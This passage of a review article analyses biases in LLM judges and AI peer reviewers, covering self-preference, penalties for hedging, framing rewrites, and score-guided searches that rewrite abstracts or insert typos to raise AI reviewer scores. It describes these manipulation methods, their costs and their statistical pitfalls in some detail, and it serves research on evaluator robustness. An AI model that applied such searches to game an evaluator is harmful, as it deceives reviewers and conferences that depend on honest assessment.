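Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how much more (or less) every model favors writer *i*'s text, and b_j is how much chooser *j* favors LLM text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when writer and chooser are the same model, so it measures self-preference in the strict sense.

All five models showed a large general preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. But γ was only 1.9 percentage points over the three datasets, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An effect of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest, but the data are public and the calculation is simple to repeat. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

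Other estimates of strict self-preference are also small and differ in sign. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own model family with how often other judges prefer that family. The difference was +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reference judgments of quality to avoid counting cases where a model preferred its own answer and that answer was better. They still found some self-preference, though less in larger models. When they rewrote both answers in one style, self-preference fell by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary, so style seems to account for much of the effect.

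### Familiar text

One explanation for a taste that models share is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and perplexity summarises how unexpected a text is to it:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | preceding words))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. LLM-written text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words to which a model assigned high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested the familiarity explanation in 2024 by relating judges' scores to perplexity. According to Żatuchin, the judges scored low-perplexity text higher no matter who had written it, which would make self-preference a special case of a preference for familiar text. If much the same prose has low perplexity for different LLMs, familiarity would also explain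 why they agree about GPT-4's product descriptions.

This matters for paraphrase experiments because an LLM that rewords a human abstract will probably make it more predictable, even if it keeps every claim. Kaneko's filter rejected candidates whose perplexity was more than 1.2 times the original's but set no lower limit, so it allowed more predictable rewrites.

Familiarity doesn't always raise scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a web search test in which an LLM judged how relevant documents were to a query. The judge did not give documents higher grades after an LLM had rewritten them, and it gave slightly more low grades. In peer review, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares ratings across different papers and finds that ratings in fully LLM-generated reviews were no higher for papers written with an LLM's help than for others.

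### Length

Length is a poor explanation for these results, although LLM judges have a reputation for preferring long answers and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists length among their known biases. Xu and colleagues told the LLMs to keep each summary between 32 and 84 words, the middle half of the human range, and the preference was still strong. In the simulation in *LLM-REVal*, papers written entirely by an LLM were shorter than human papers on the same topics but scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher.

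Neither experiment varied length alone, so a small effect of length is still possible. But length is unlikely to matter much when only the abstract is paraphrased, because the paper barely grows. If a 200-word abstract grows by a fifth, an 8,000-word paper becomes 0.5% longer.

### Certainty

Of the four explanations, certainty has the best experimental support in peer review. Besides the native and non-native versions, *Style over Substance?* includes a confident and a cautious version of every paper, with instructions to keep the scope, evidence and meaning of each claim. All six reviewers preferred the confident one:

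| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average ratings (confident / cautious) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% of the papers scored above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Confidence also mattered more than polish in a smaller test with 126 papers. All six reviewers gave the higher score more often to confident non-native writing than to cautious native writing, although for GPT-5.5 and Gemini the difference could have been due to chance.

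Most of the effect is a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions scored significantly below the originals with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored significantly above them with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. The researchers then edited only individual expressions. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three reviewers in this test. Removing boosters, words such as "clearly" that stress certainty, had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because a typical ICLR paper has few hedges to remove, adding hedges can lower its score more than removing them can raise it.

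Whether this is a bias depends on what the hedges mean. A human reviewer could also reasonably conclude from nine times the usual number of hedges that the authors doubt their work. The case for bias is strongest where the evaluator can see the evidence directly and the hedge adds nothing to it. In paraphrase experiments, a rewriter can change the number of hedges without being asked to, and an embedding check won't reveal the change.

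### Typos and synonyms chosen by search

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Breaking the Reviewer*, where they changed characters, words or the style of sentences in 523 ICLR papers. Between 71% and 92% of the papers scored at least a point higher after the changes, depending on the method and the AI reviewer. The reviewers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1.

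These small edits came from a score-guided search rather than generic paraphrasing, because the evaluator's output determined where they were made and which were kept. The procedure first had the AI reviewer write a review and looked for passages of the paper that reappeared in it. It then tried changes in those passages, such as misspellings, extra punctuation or synonyms, and searched for the version with the largest score increase. This took an average of 25 to 69 queries to the model per paper.

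Lin and colleagues' criterion for success, a one-point rise, is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it applies to the total of eight scores for aspects such as originality, clarity and impact. If each score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the errors were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 50 equally good versions would then appear 3.2 points better than the original. The average increases they report are between 2.4 and 4.7 points, so selection could account for a large part of them. Their significance tests don't correct for this selection, because they compare the original scores with the scores of versions the search had selected.

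The results for typos support the same conclusion. Misspelling words raised scores nearly as often as replacing them with synonyms or changing the style of whole sentences, with success rates of 81% to 91% for one method of misspelling. This is probably because almost any small change moves scores slightly up or down, so a search that keeps the best result will find a gain, and not because AI reviewers prefer misspellings.

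### The size of the effect

When recent AI reviewers rate whole papers, rewording that doesn't change how confidently the claims are stated changes the average rating by about 0.1 points or less on a ten-point scale. The larger figures, 0.25 points for polishing in *LLM-REVal* and 0.4 for ICLR papers in Kaneko's baseline, come from comparisons that do less to rule out chance, so they are better read as upper estimates. Paraphrasing can have a larger effect when it adds or removes hedges. The most sensitive reviewers rated confident and cautious versions half a point or more apart, though few paraphrases would change a paper's tone that much.

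The effect is also larger when the evaluator has to choose between two short texts. GPT-5.5 gave the native and non-native versions of a paper the same rating 69% of the time, but a forced choice doesn't allow ties, so even a slight preference can decide it. In the hiring experiment, the evaluator saw only the summaries, and the human versions had a median length of 50 words. A paraphrased abstract, by contrast, is a small part of a paper whose methods and results have not changed. The effect in forced choices also depends on the type of text. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the models chose LLM-written product descriptions 78% of the time on average, but LLM-written paper abstracts only 61% of the time.

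## Rewriting that changes the framing of the same findings

A framing rewrite deliberately makes a paper sound more or less certain, which a generic paraphrase may do by accident. The methods and results are supposed to stay the same. The most detailed evidence on framing comes from Li and colleagues, who rewrote the same papers in opposite directions along six dimensions and compared the ratings.

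### Six dimensions, two directions

The 120 papers were ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating. Li and colleagues anonymized the LaTeX source of each paper. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper in full twelve times, once in each direction of each dimension, producing 2,880 new manuscripts. Every rewrite started from the original.

The examples below are invented and again use the caching method that cuts translation time by 18%. The study labels the more assertive, prominent or elaborate version "positive", but the label does not mean that the version is better.

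| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Caching beats the standard method on all three datasets and saves 18% of running time on average. | On three datasets, average running time was 18% lower with caching than without. |
| Novelty | We introduce a new caching method that makes translation faster. | We describe a caching method that appears to differ from earlier ones and may make translation faster. |
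| Scope | Caching makes machine translation faster. | Caching made translation faster on the three datasets we tested. |
| Contribution structure | We make two contributions: a caching method and a test of it on three datasets. | We store intermediate results for reuse and then test the effect on three datasets. |
| Technical register | The decoder stores the representation of each processed token and retrieves it at every subsequent step. | The model saves what it has already worked out and uses it again later. |
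| Vocabulary and syntax | The elimination of redundant computation yields a reduction in latency. | The method is faster because it does not repeat work. |

Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) rated the originals and all the rewrites under both the standard and stricter prompts. They were not told which version they were reading. The averages below include the rewrites that scored badly, so there is no selection effect.

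### Which kinds of framing matter

Averaged over both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts, ratings changed as follows:

| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version | Gap | Papers whose positive version scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.59 | 116 of 120 |
| Novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.54 | 117 |
| Scope | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.43 | 113 |
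| Contribution structure | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.14 | 79 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.11 | 73 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.01 | 62 |

The framing of evidence, novelty and scope clearly mattered most. The weak-accept share was 13 percentage points higher for versions that framed the evidence positively than for those that framed it negatively. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. Contribution structure and technical register had small effects, though the positive version scored higher on too many papers for chance to be a good explanation. Vocabulary and syntax had no measurable effect.

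An author would find the effect less dependable than the last column suggests, because each paper's result averages 20 ratings of positive versions and 20 of negative ones. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the true gap is 0.59, the positive version would score higher on about 97% of papers with that much averaging, but on only about two-thirds with one rating per version.

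To check whether relying on single reviews affected the results, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review the same PDFs three times. Using the mean of three reviews instead of one changed the twelve average effects by 0.04 points on average and by 0.10 at most. The single review was one of the three, so the agreement looks somewhat closer than it is, but differences as large as those for evidence and novelty are too big to be explained by the use of single reviews.

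### Why each dimension needs two versions

Papers gained a little even when the rewriter made their contributions *less* prominent, but they lost a third of a point when it stated their novelty cautiously. If the experiment had included only positive versions, contribution structure would have appeared slightly more effective than novelty, at +0.192 against +0.187.

A rewrite can change a score for reasons that have nothing to do with its direction. An LLM has gone over every paragraph, and it may have fixed awkward sentences or introduced new ones. If that general effect is r and the effect of direction is d, then

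positive version's gain = r + d

negative version's gain = r − d

so r is the average of the two gains and d is half the gap between them. For contribution structure, r is 0.12 and d is 0.07, which means that most of the positive version's gain has nothing to do with making contributions prominent. For novelty, r is −0.08 and d is 0.27.

This split assumes that both instructions move the text equally far from the original, which may not be true. Authors already tend to present their work confidently, so a cautious rewrite can change the text more than an assertive one, and r would then be negative even if rewriting as such had no effect. The gap doesn't depend on this assumption because it compares the two rewrites directly. It is also unaffected by luck in the original's rating, since an unluckily low first rating raises both gains by the same amount, which cancels when one is subtracted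 from the other. The gap is therefore the most reliable number in the study, especially since the gains vary so much with the starting score.

### Differences among reviewers and rewriters

The five reviewers mostly agree on which version is better and disagree on whether either is better than the original. These are the average changes under the standard prompt:

| AI reviewer | Original rating | Change over all twelve versions | Assertive novelty | Cautious novelty |
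| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.7 | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.9 | +0.11 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | +0.08 | +0.33 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.48 |

The framing of novelty barely changes GPT-5.5's ratings. Cautious wording changes Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ratings more than assertive wording does, perhaps because its ratings start so high that only a 10 would be a large improvement.

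Sonnet 5 is the exception. Under the standard prompt, it rated the rewritten papers below the originals in 23 of the 24 combinations of rewriter, dimension and direction. It still scored assertive statements of novelty more than a third of a point higher than cautious ones. But an author who had an LLM make the paper more assertive, as the study's general results suggest, would on average lose points with this reviewer.

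Li and colleagues do not explain why Sonnet 5 gives rewrites lower scores, but other models do the same. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average of 4.68 and the confident versions 4.58. The drop was larger with Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 5.29 to 4.74. These drops may be an artefact of the rewriting instructions, which said to remove all references to an appendix. The reviewers never received the appendices, so if the originals kept such references, they may have seemed to have more proofs and experiments behind them. The comparison between the confident and cautious versions doesn't have this problem, since both followed the same instructions.

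It is also hard to tell which papers stand to gain. The reviewers in Li and colleagues' experiment ranked the rewritten papers similarly, with correlations of around 0.7, but their score changes were almost uncorrelated. A paper that gained a lot with one reviewer was hardly more likely than any other to gain with another. Part of this disagreement must be noise, because each paper's average change subtracts a single rating of the original, and any error in that rating shifts the whole average. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the average changes had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across papers, and the variation in a single rating from one repeat to the next could account for most of that. This design would therefore struggle to detect any real agreement between reviewers about which papers benefit.

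The choice of rewriter affects the score gap between the two versions. Under the standard prompt, the gap for evidence was 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.30 when GPT-5.5 did. For novelty, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.39. Opus 4.8's positive evidence versions produced the largest average gain of any single-dimension rewrite, 0.93 points, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reviewed them under the stricter prompt. Opus 4.8 may have followed the instructions more thoroughly or found more effective wording. Self-preference doesn't seem to play a part, since under the standard prompt GPT-5.5's review scores rose by an average of 0.05 points for its own rewrites and 0.08 for Opus 4.8's.

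### Changes in the smaller grades

If framing only made papers more pleasant to read, it should mainly raise the grade for presentation. In fact, that grade hardly moves. The table gives the average changes under the standard prompt, on the scale from 1 to 4, with the positive version first:

| Dimension | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | +0.07 / −0.15 | +0.09 / −0.07 | +0.04 / +0.02 |
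| Novelty | +0.08 / −0.14 | +0.06 / −0.10 | +0.06 / −0.01 |
| Scope | +0.05 / −0.16 | +0.07 / 0.00 | +0.05 / +0.04 |

The overall rating follows the same pattern. When Li and colleagues compared the rewrites of each paper, changes in the rating correlated with changes in the contribution grade at 0.17 to 0.84, depending on the rewriter, reviewer and prompt. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.69 for soundness and only 0.02 to 0.24 for presentation. These correlations don't show that a higher contribution grade causes a higher rating, since the grades and the rating could all reflect one general impression of the paper.

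*Style over Substance?* reports a similar result with a different review form and different papers. Confident wording raised the grades for soundness, significance and evidence with all six LLM reviewers, but raised the clarity grade with only three. When the versions differed in native or non-native style, four reviewers graded the native style as clearer, and the grades for the science stayed largely the same. So these models can reflect a difference in style mainly in the clarity grade, but they fail to do this when the difference is in how confident the wording is.

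### How far the content stayed the same

This matters less if the positive versions also made stronger claims. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the science but did not require every sentence to keep its meaning. Their automatic checks would catch a lost citation but not a sentence in the discussion that claimed slightly more than the original.

The instructions also required the rewriters to revise nearly every substantial paragraph and make the new framing visible in every major section. Changing more sentences gives a rewriter more chances to alter a claim.

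How much this matters depends on the dimension. Broader scope is the most obvious risk, since "caching makes machine translation faster" covers datasets that nobody tested. The rewriter was allowed to broaden claims only as far as the paper supported them, but it also judged how far that was. For evidence, the positive instruction was to make results more prominent and to state more clearly which methods, baselines and datasets were being compared. Clearer comparisons make a paper easier to check, and readers may be right to trust it more. Some of the gain for evidence, the largest in the study, could therefore be deserved. The nearly unchanged presentation grade suggests that the reviewers did not find these versions much clearer, but it is not conclusive.

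The result for novelty is better supported, because *Style over Substance?* tested a similar effect under tighter limits. The confident versions scored higher even though 80% of their sentences, and 72% of those in the cautious versions, were identical to the original. But the printed examples show that even small edits can add a claim the original did not make. When the researchers ran their own paper through the rewriter, a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content became one that it "preserves" the content. Elsewhere, a statement that papers "differ" in content became one that they "invariably differ".

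This kind of drift probably enlarges the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain them entirely, because the tighter experiment found the same preference with different papers, a different rewriter and mostly different reviewers.

### The cost of caution

For novelty and scope, the negative versions lowered ratings about twice as much as the positive versions raised them. The drops were often large enough to affect acceptance. Under the standard prompt, cautious statements of novelty moved 11.2% of ratings from 6 or above to below 6, and 3.8% in the other direction. Assertive statements moved 7.2% up across that threshold and 4.0% down.

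The scope results show most clearly that something is wrong with the grading. A narrower claim needs less evidence, so if a paper reports the same three datasets but stops implying that its method works everywhere, its soundness grade should stay the same or rise. Narrowing the claims left the soundness grade unchanged and lowered the contribution grade by 0.16. Broader claims on the same evidence raised the soundness grade by 0.07, although they are harder to support.

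The review form may contribute to this. The standard prompt includes "narrow scope" and claims that go beyond the evidence among the typical reasons for a 5. A model can detect narrow scope from a sentence in which the authors say what they did not test, so stating a weakness openly may supply part of the criticism. To detect overclaiming, the model has to compare the claims with the results. Leysen and colleagues cite a related finding that LLM reviews mention limitations the authors point out far more often than human reviews do.

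LLM judges have also penalized cautious wording outside peer review. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether phrases that express certainty or doubt change a judge's verdict on an answer when its correctness stays the same. Most of the models were biased against both kinds of phrases, and more strongly against those that express doubt.

It is less certain how much of the penalty comes from the hedges themselves. *Style over Substance?* used a program to insert hedges into the confident versions and boosters into the cautious ones, and both edits tended to lower scores. With GPT-5.5, added hedges lowered the scores of 23% of papers and raised those of 7%, while added boosters lowered 21% and raised 7%. The two edits also had similar effects with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and only Sonnet 4.6 reacted much more strongly to the hedges. Scores may have fallen because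 the program produced clumsy sentences or papers that mixed confident and cautious language. The preference for complete confident versions over complete cautious ones is better evidence, because an LLM wrote both as continuous prose. That preference held for both accepted and rejected papers, with one exception in twelve comparisons.

Neither experiment established which version of a paper described its evidence best, and some of the cautious rewrites surely undersold solid results. But if ratings fall when the wording becomes more careful but the results don't change, an author who corrects an overclaim should also expect lower ratings, at least on average and with most of these models.

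Authors already have reasons to avoid caution. According to *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), 27% of biomedical papers do not discuss their limitations, partly because authors fear that admitting major weaknesses will lead to rejection. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) measured the rhetoric of 8,485 ICLR submissions and found that confident or visionary framing predicted more citations and media mentions, even among papers with similar reviewer scores. This is a correlation, and the boldly framed papers may have been more important in ways the scores missed. The same study found that rhetoric became sharply stronger after 2023 and linked the rise to LLM writing tools. If AI reviewers also score assertive papers higher, authors would have another reason to use those tools to make their framing bolder.

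## Searching for the wording that scores highest

A framing rewrite relies on a guess about what AI reviewers reward. An author who can run an AI reviewer can instead try many versions of a text and keep the one with the highest rating. Two experiments from 2026 did this with abstracts and left the rest of each paper unchanged. Kaneko's search showed the rewriter the scores of earlier attempts. The search in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, by researchers at Oxford and MBZUAI, got its best results without showing the rewriter any scores.

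### How Kaneko's search works

Kaneko treats the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original abstract and x′ a paraphrase of it. The AI reviewer rates the paper eight times with x′ in place of x, which gives the ratings r_1 to r_8. The search tries to maximise

s(x′) = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_8) / 8

subject to two constraints:

similarity(x, x′) ≥ 0.85

perplexity(x′) ≤ 1.2 × perplexity(x)

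The first constraint uses BERTScore to preserve the meaning, and the second screens out awkward wording. Kaneko set both thresholds by trying several values on a separate set of papers.

After a first round of plain paraphrases, the search runs for 32 steps. At each step, the rewriter receives eight earlier paraphrases with their scores and writes eight new ones, and a program drops any that break a constraint. The search then selects the highest-scoring paraphrase from the whole run.

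In Kaneko's description, the rewriter receives the eight paraphrases from the previous step, but in the pseudocode it receives the eight best so far. This affects how long a paraphrase that scored well by chance can misdirect the search. It would drop out of the examples after one step under the description, but could stay there for the whole run under the pseudocode.

The search needs 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 reviews per paper, not counting the starting round. No conference would review one paper that many times, so an author would have to run the search on their own AI reviewer and hope that the highest-scoring draft also does well with the conference's reviewer.

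### Gains at five conferences

Five models served as rewriters. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also the reviewers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, two models with public weights, only rewrote. The table gives the average scores of the winning abstracts, as a range from the least to the most successful rewriter:

| Conference | Scale | Original | Rewriter saw only the abstract | Rewriter saw the whole paper |
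| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACL | 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.8–3.5 | 3.2–3.8 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.9–4.5 | 4.4–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 3.0–3.6 | 3.2–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 4.4–5.4 | 5.3–5.7 |

Kaneko's paper labels the last two columns the other way round, but this must be a mistake. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 could not read PDFs and worked only from abstracts, yet their scores are in the column labelled for whole papers. Kaneko also writes that seeing the whole paper gave better results, which is true only if the labels are switched.

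With the labels corrected, access to the whole paper raised the score for all three rewriters at all five conferences, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, possibly because the rewriters could add facts from the paper to the abstract. If so, part of the gain comes from content rather than wording.

The three doctoral students who rated the plain paraphrases also rated the versions chosen by the search. Their average ratings for preserved meaning were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 out of 2, about the same as for plain paraphrases. PAIR, an existing attack method with no constraint on meaning, got only 0.5 to 0.7. But the students' averages imply that 13% to 27% of their ratings were below 2, and a search for high scores will tend to keep changes that make a paper look stronger, such as a lost hedge. Kaneko does not report whether the gains were as large for abstracts that all three students considered fully equivalent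 to the originals.

For ICLR papers, Kaneko also compared the AI ratings with those of the conference's human reviewers. On average, the AI reviewers rated the original papers 0.4 points lower than the humans had, and rated the versions with winning abstracts 0.9 to 1.9 points higher. But the human reviewers never saw the new abstracts, and might have rated those versions higher too.

### Luck in the winning score

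Kaneko does not mention re-scoring the winning abstracts. If the reported scores are the ones that decided which abstract won, they are too high. In the earlier example of a search this size, luck added 1 point to the winner's score when single reviews had a standard deviation of 1 point, and half a point when it was 0.5. The ICLR gains were between 1.0 and 2.2 points. With the larger standard deviation, luck could therefore account for all of the smallest gain and nearly half of the largest.

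The plain-paraphrase baseline had as many abstracts as the guided search, so comparing the two could show how much of the gain is luck. On ICLR papers, the guided search beat the baseline by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The paper doesn't say whether the baseline's score is that of its best abstract or an average over all of them. If it is the best abstract's score, both methods benefited from luck to a similar extent, and the difference is a fair estimate of what the guidance added. If it is an average, only the guided search benefited from luck, and subtracting a full point for this would leave a difference of −0.4 to 0.8 points. Kaneko's conclusion that the reviewer's feedback is important therefore depends on which score was used.

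Kaneko also shows that scores rose steadily over the 32 steps, and takes this as a sign that the search finds better wording. But if the curves show the best score so far, they cannot fall, and luck alone would make them rise.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the size of such overstatement. They had LLMs repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and keep a new version if it did better on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final test score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on fresh questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In runs where the starting instructions were already good, scores on the 16 test questions rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on fresh questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

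The noise in these experiments comes from the choice of test questions, not from an inconsistent judge, so the figures don't carry over to AI reviewers. But both cases involve selecting the wording that scores highest, and the remedy for both is to score that wording again on a fresh sample. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, the average overstatement disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

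For Kaneko's search, the equivalent would be eight fresh reviews of the original and eight of the highest-scoring version, which would add less than 1% to the cost. If review scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain for one paper would still be uncertain by about half a point, but the average gain over the 128 papers from a conference would be uncertain by only 0.04 points.

### What other reviewers thought of the winners

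The best evidence that Kaneko's search found something real comes from having different AI reviewers rate the winning abstracts, since their ratings contain no selection effect. These are the averages over the five conferences:

| Rewriter | Reviewer used in the search | Other reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The original papers averaged 2.7, so scores rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points with the reviewer used in the search and by 0.5 to 1.1 points with the others. Roughly a third to three-fifths of the gain therefore carried over to the other reviewers. These averages mix scales that run from 1–5 to 0–10, so a point has no fixed meaning, but the comparison within each row is still fair.

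Even the gains that carried over may be somewhat too large, because scores in this low-scoring sample may have regressed to the mean. Plain paraphrases from the same papers averaged 3.0 over the five conferences, and the winners scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than these paraphrases with the other reviewers. This difference is probably the fairest available estimate of what the search achieved. For two of the three rewriters, it is about a third of the headline gain or less.

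Some of the gain that did not carry over may reflect one model's consistent preferences rather than luck. In Kaneko's test of a defence, paraphrasing the winning abstracts again lowered their scores, which could likewise mean that the exact wording mattered or only that the new reviews happened to be less favourable.

Kaneko measured the tone of the AI reviewer's comments with a sentiment classifier and found almost no relation between tone and score gain, although the content of the comments changed more when the gain was larger. This is another reason to doubt that the higher scores reflected a more favorable assessment of the paper, because the comments should then have become more positive as the score rose.

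### What the rewriter learns from the scores

Guided search can beat plain paraphrase even if the rewriter learns nothing from the scores. Paraphrases vary by chance, so picking the best of 256 will find some that really do score higher. To show that the scores also help the rewriter write better versions, an experiment has to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection.

The rewriter may well learn little. If single reviews have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of eight reviews has a standard error of about 0.35. Suppose the true scores of eight paraphrases vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which would be a lot for versions with the same meaning. Then only about a quarter of the variance in the scores the rewriter receives comes from real differences between the paraphrases. It could easily pick up a false pattern, such as that abstracts opening with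 the dataset score lower.

LLMs can use scores when the scores are more reliable. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) tested an early version of this method, in which an LLM wrote instructions for another model after seeing earlier instructions and their accuracy. The LLM wrote better instructions when it saw the accuracy figures than when it saw the same instructions sorted from worst to best without the figures. Since the sorted list still showed which instructions scored higher, this experiment shows that the figures help more than a ranking alone, but it doesn't compare them with having no feedback.

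Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, used a more direct test. They gave an LLM 20 attempts to choose settings for training a neural network that predicts the behaviour of physical systems. They then went back to points in the middle of a run, shuffled the scores among the earlier attempts and had the LLM choose again. Its choice changed in all 18 runs they tested, typically by about as much as switching one of the twelve settings. Writing the same scores in a different notation had no such effect. So the LLM took into account which attempt had received which score, though the test doesn't show that it drew the right conclusions. Even before any feedback, its first choice was typically better than about 92% of randomly chosen settings.

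The same test would work for abstracts. If a rewriter's best abstracts score just as high when it is given shuffled scores as when it is given the correct ones, all of the gain comes from selecting the highest-scoring rewrites.

Research on computer programs written by LLMs suggests that most of the improvement often comes from selecting the best of many candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search, in which an LLM builds on programs that scored well, with independent sampling, in which it writes each program without seeing the others. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of programs had given evolutionary search about six times as much computation. When the researchers equalized computation and removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolutionary search was ahead by 5%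 or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one task, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that simple sampling did about as well as elaborate systems in a search for mathematical bounds.

Unequal computation is probably not a problem in Kaneko's comparison, because adding eight short examples to a prompt takes little computation compared with reviewing a whole paper eight times.

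### Selecting abstracts without showing the scores

The Oxford and MBZUAI experiment comes close to testing selection alone. In each of five rounds, the rewriter produces four new abstracts, and the AI reviewer rates each of them six times. The abstract with the highest average overall rating becomes the starting point for the next round if it scores higher than the current one. The process usually requires 20 abstracts and 120 reviews, compared with Kaneko's 2,048 reviews. For a conference paper, it costs about a dollar and takes about five minutes.

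The researchers tried three strategies. One preserves the exact meaning of the abstract, and in one variant the rewriter sees the scores of earlier versions. Another exaggerates the paper's contributions. The third, which they call rewriting, writes a new abstract using a summary of the whole paper. It worked best with both reviewers, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In this strategy, the rewriter sees neither ratings nor comments, so the reviewer's scores affect the result only by determining which abstract is kept.

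The success of this strategy therefore doesn't show that an LLM can learn a reviewer's tastes from scores. It also doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase, because the rewriter was told to make the abstract clearer and more persuasive without adding unsupported claims, and it could add facts found only in the body of the paper. An abstract improved in these ways may deserve a somewhat higher rating.

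### Successes and averages

The main results come from 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written submissions to ICLR 2025 and half AI-generated papers from Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. The AI reviewer rated the original and the chosen abstract eight times each. These reviews seem to be separate from the six used in the search, so lucky ratings during the search should not inflate the chosen abstract's score.

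*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* gives three headline figures, all for the best of the three strategies on each paper:

- The average rating rose for more than 60% of papers.
- The rise was statistically significant for about 38%.
- Among those 38%, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

The 60% is not evidence that rewriting had any effect. If none of the rewrites changed the true score, each of the four abstracts would be equally likely to have the highest average, so at least one of the three rewrites would beat the original for 75% of papers, or somewhat fewer because of ties.

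The 38% is much more convincing. A useless rewrite passes the significance test at most about 5% of the time, so if all three rewrites were useless, at least one would pass for no more than about 15% of papers. Most of the successes must therefore be real.

The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 points are averages over only the successes, the papers whose gains passed the significance test. If every other paper counted as a gain of zero, the averages would fall to about 0.5 and 0.3 points. The successes are also bound to look large because small gains don't pass the test. If single reviews have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of eight reviews has to be about 0.8 points to pass.

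### Which papers gained most

The search worked best for papers with low ratings. Among papers whose original version averaged below 4 from the AI reviewer, a clear rejection, more than half had a significant gain, and those gains averaged at least 1.25 points. Among papers rated between 4 and 7, under 30% had a significant gain, and the average gain was about 0.75 points.

Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation here than for single reviews, because the researchers grouped papers by the average of eight reviews. If a paper's individual reviews have a standard deviation of 1 point and true scores across papers have a standard deviation of 2, an unchanged paper that starts two points below the mean would rise by less than 0.1 points on average. The weaker papers may instead have had worse abstracts, or the reviewer may have had more room to raise their ratings.

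The rewriting strategy had smaller effects on published papers. The researchers tested it on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, using the journal's criteria for the reviews. Scores rose significantly for four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, where about one in 20 would be expected by chance. These papers are about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract makes up 1.5% of the text instead of 3.5%, and changes to it may matter less.

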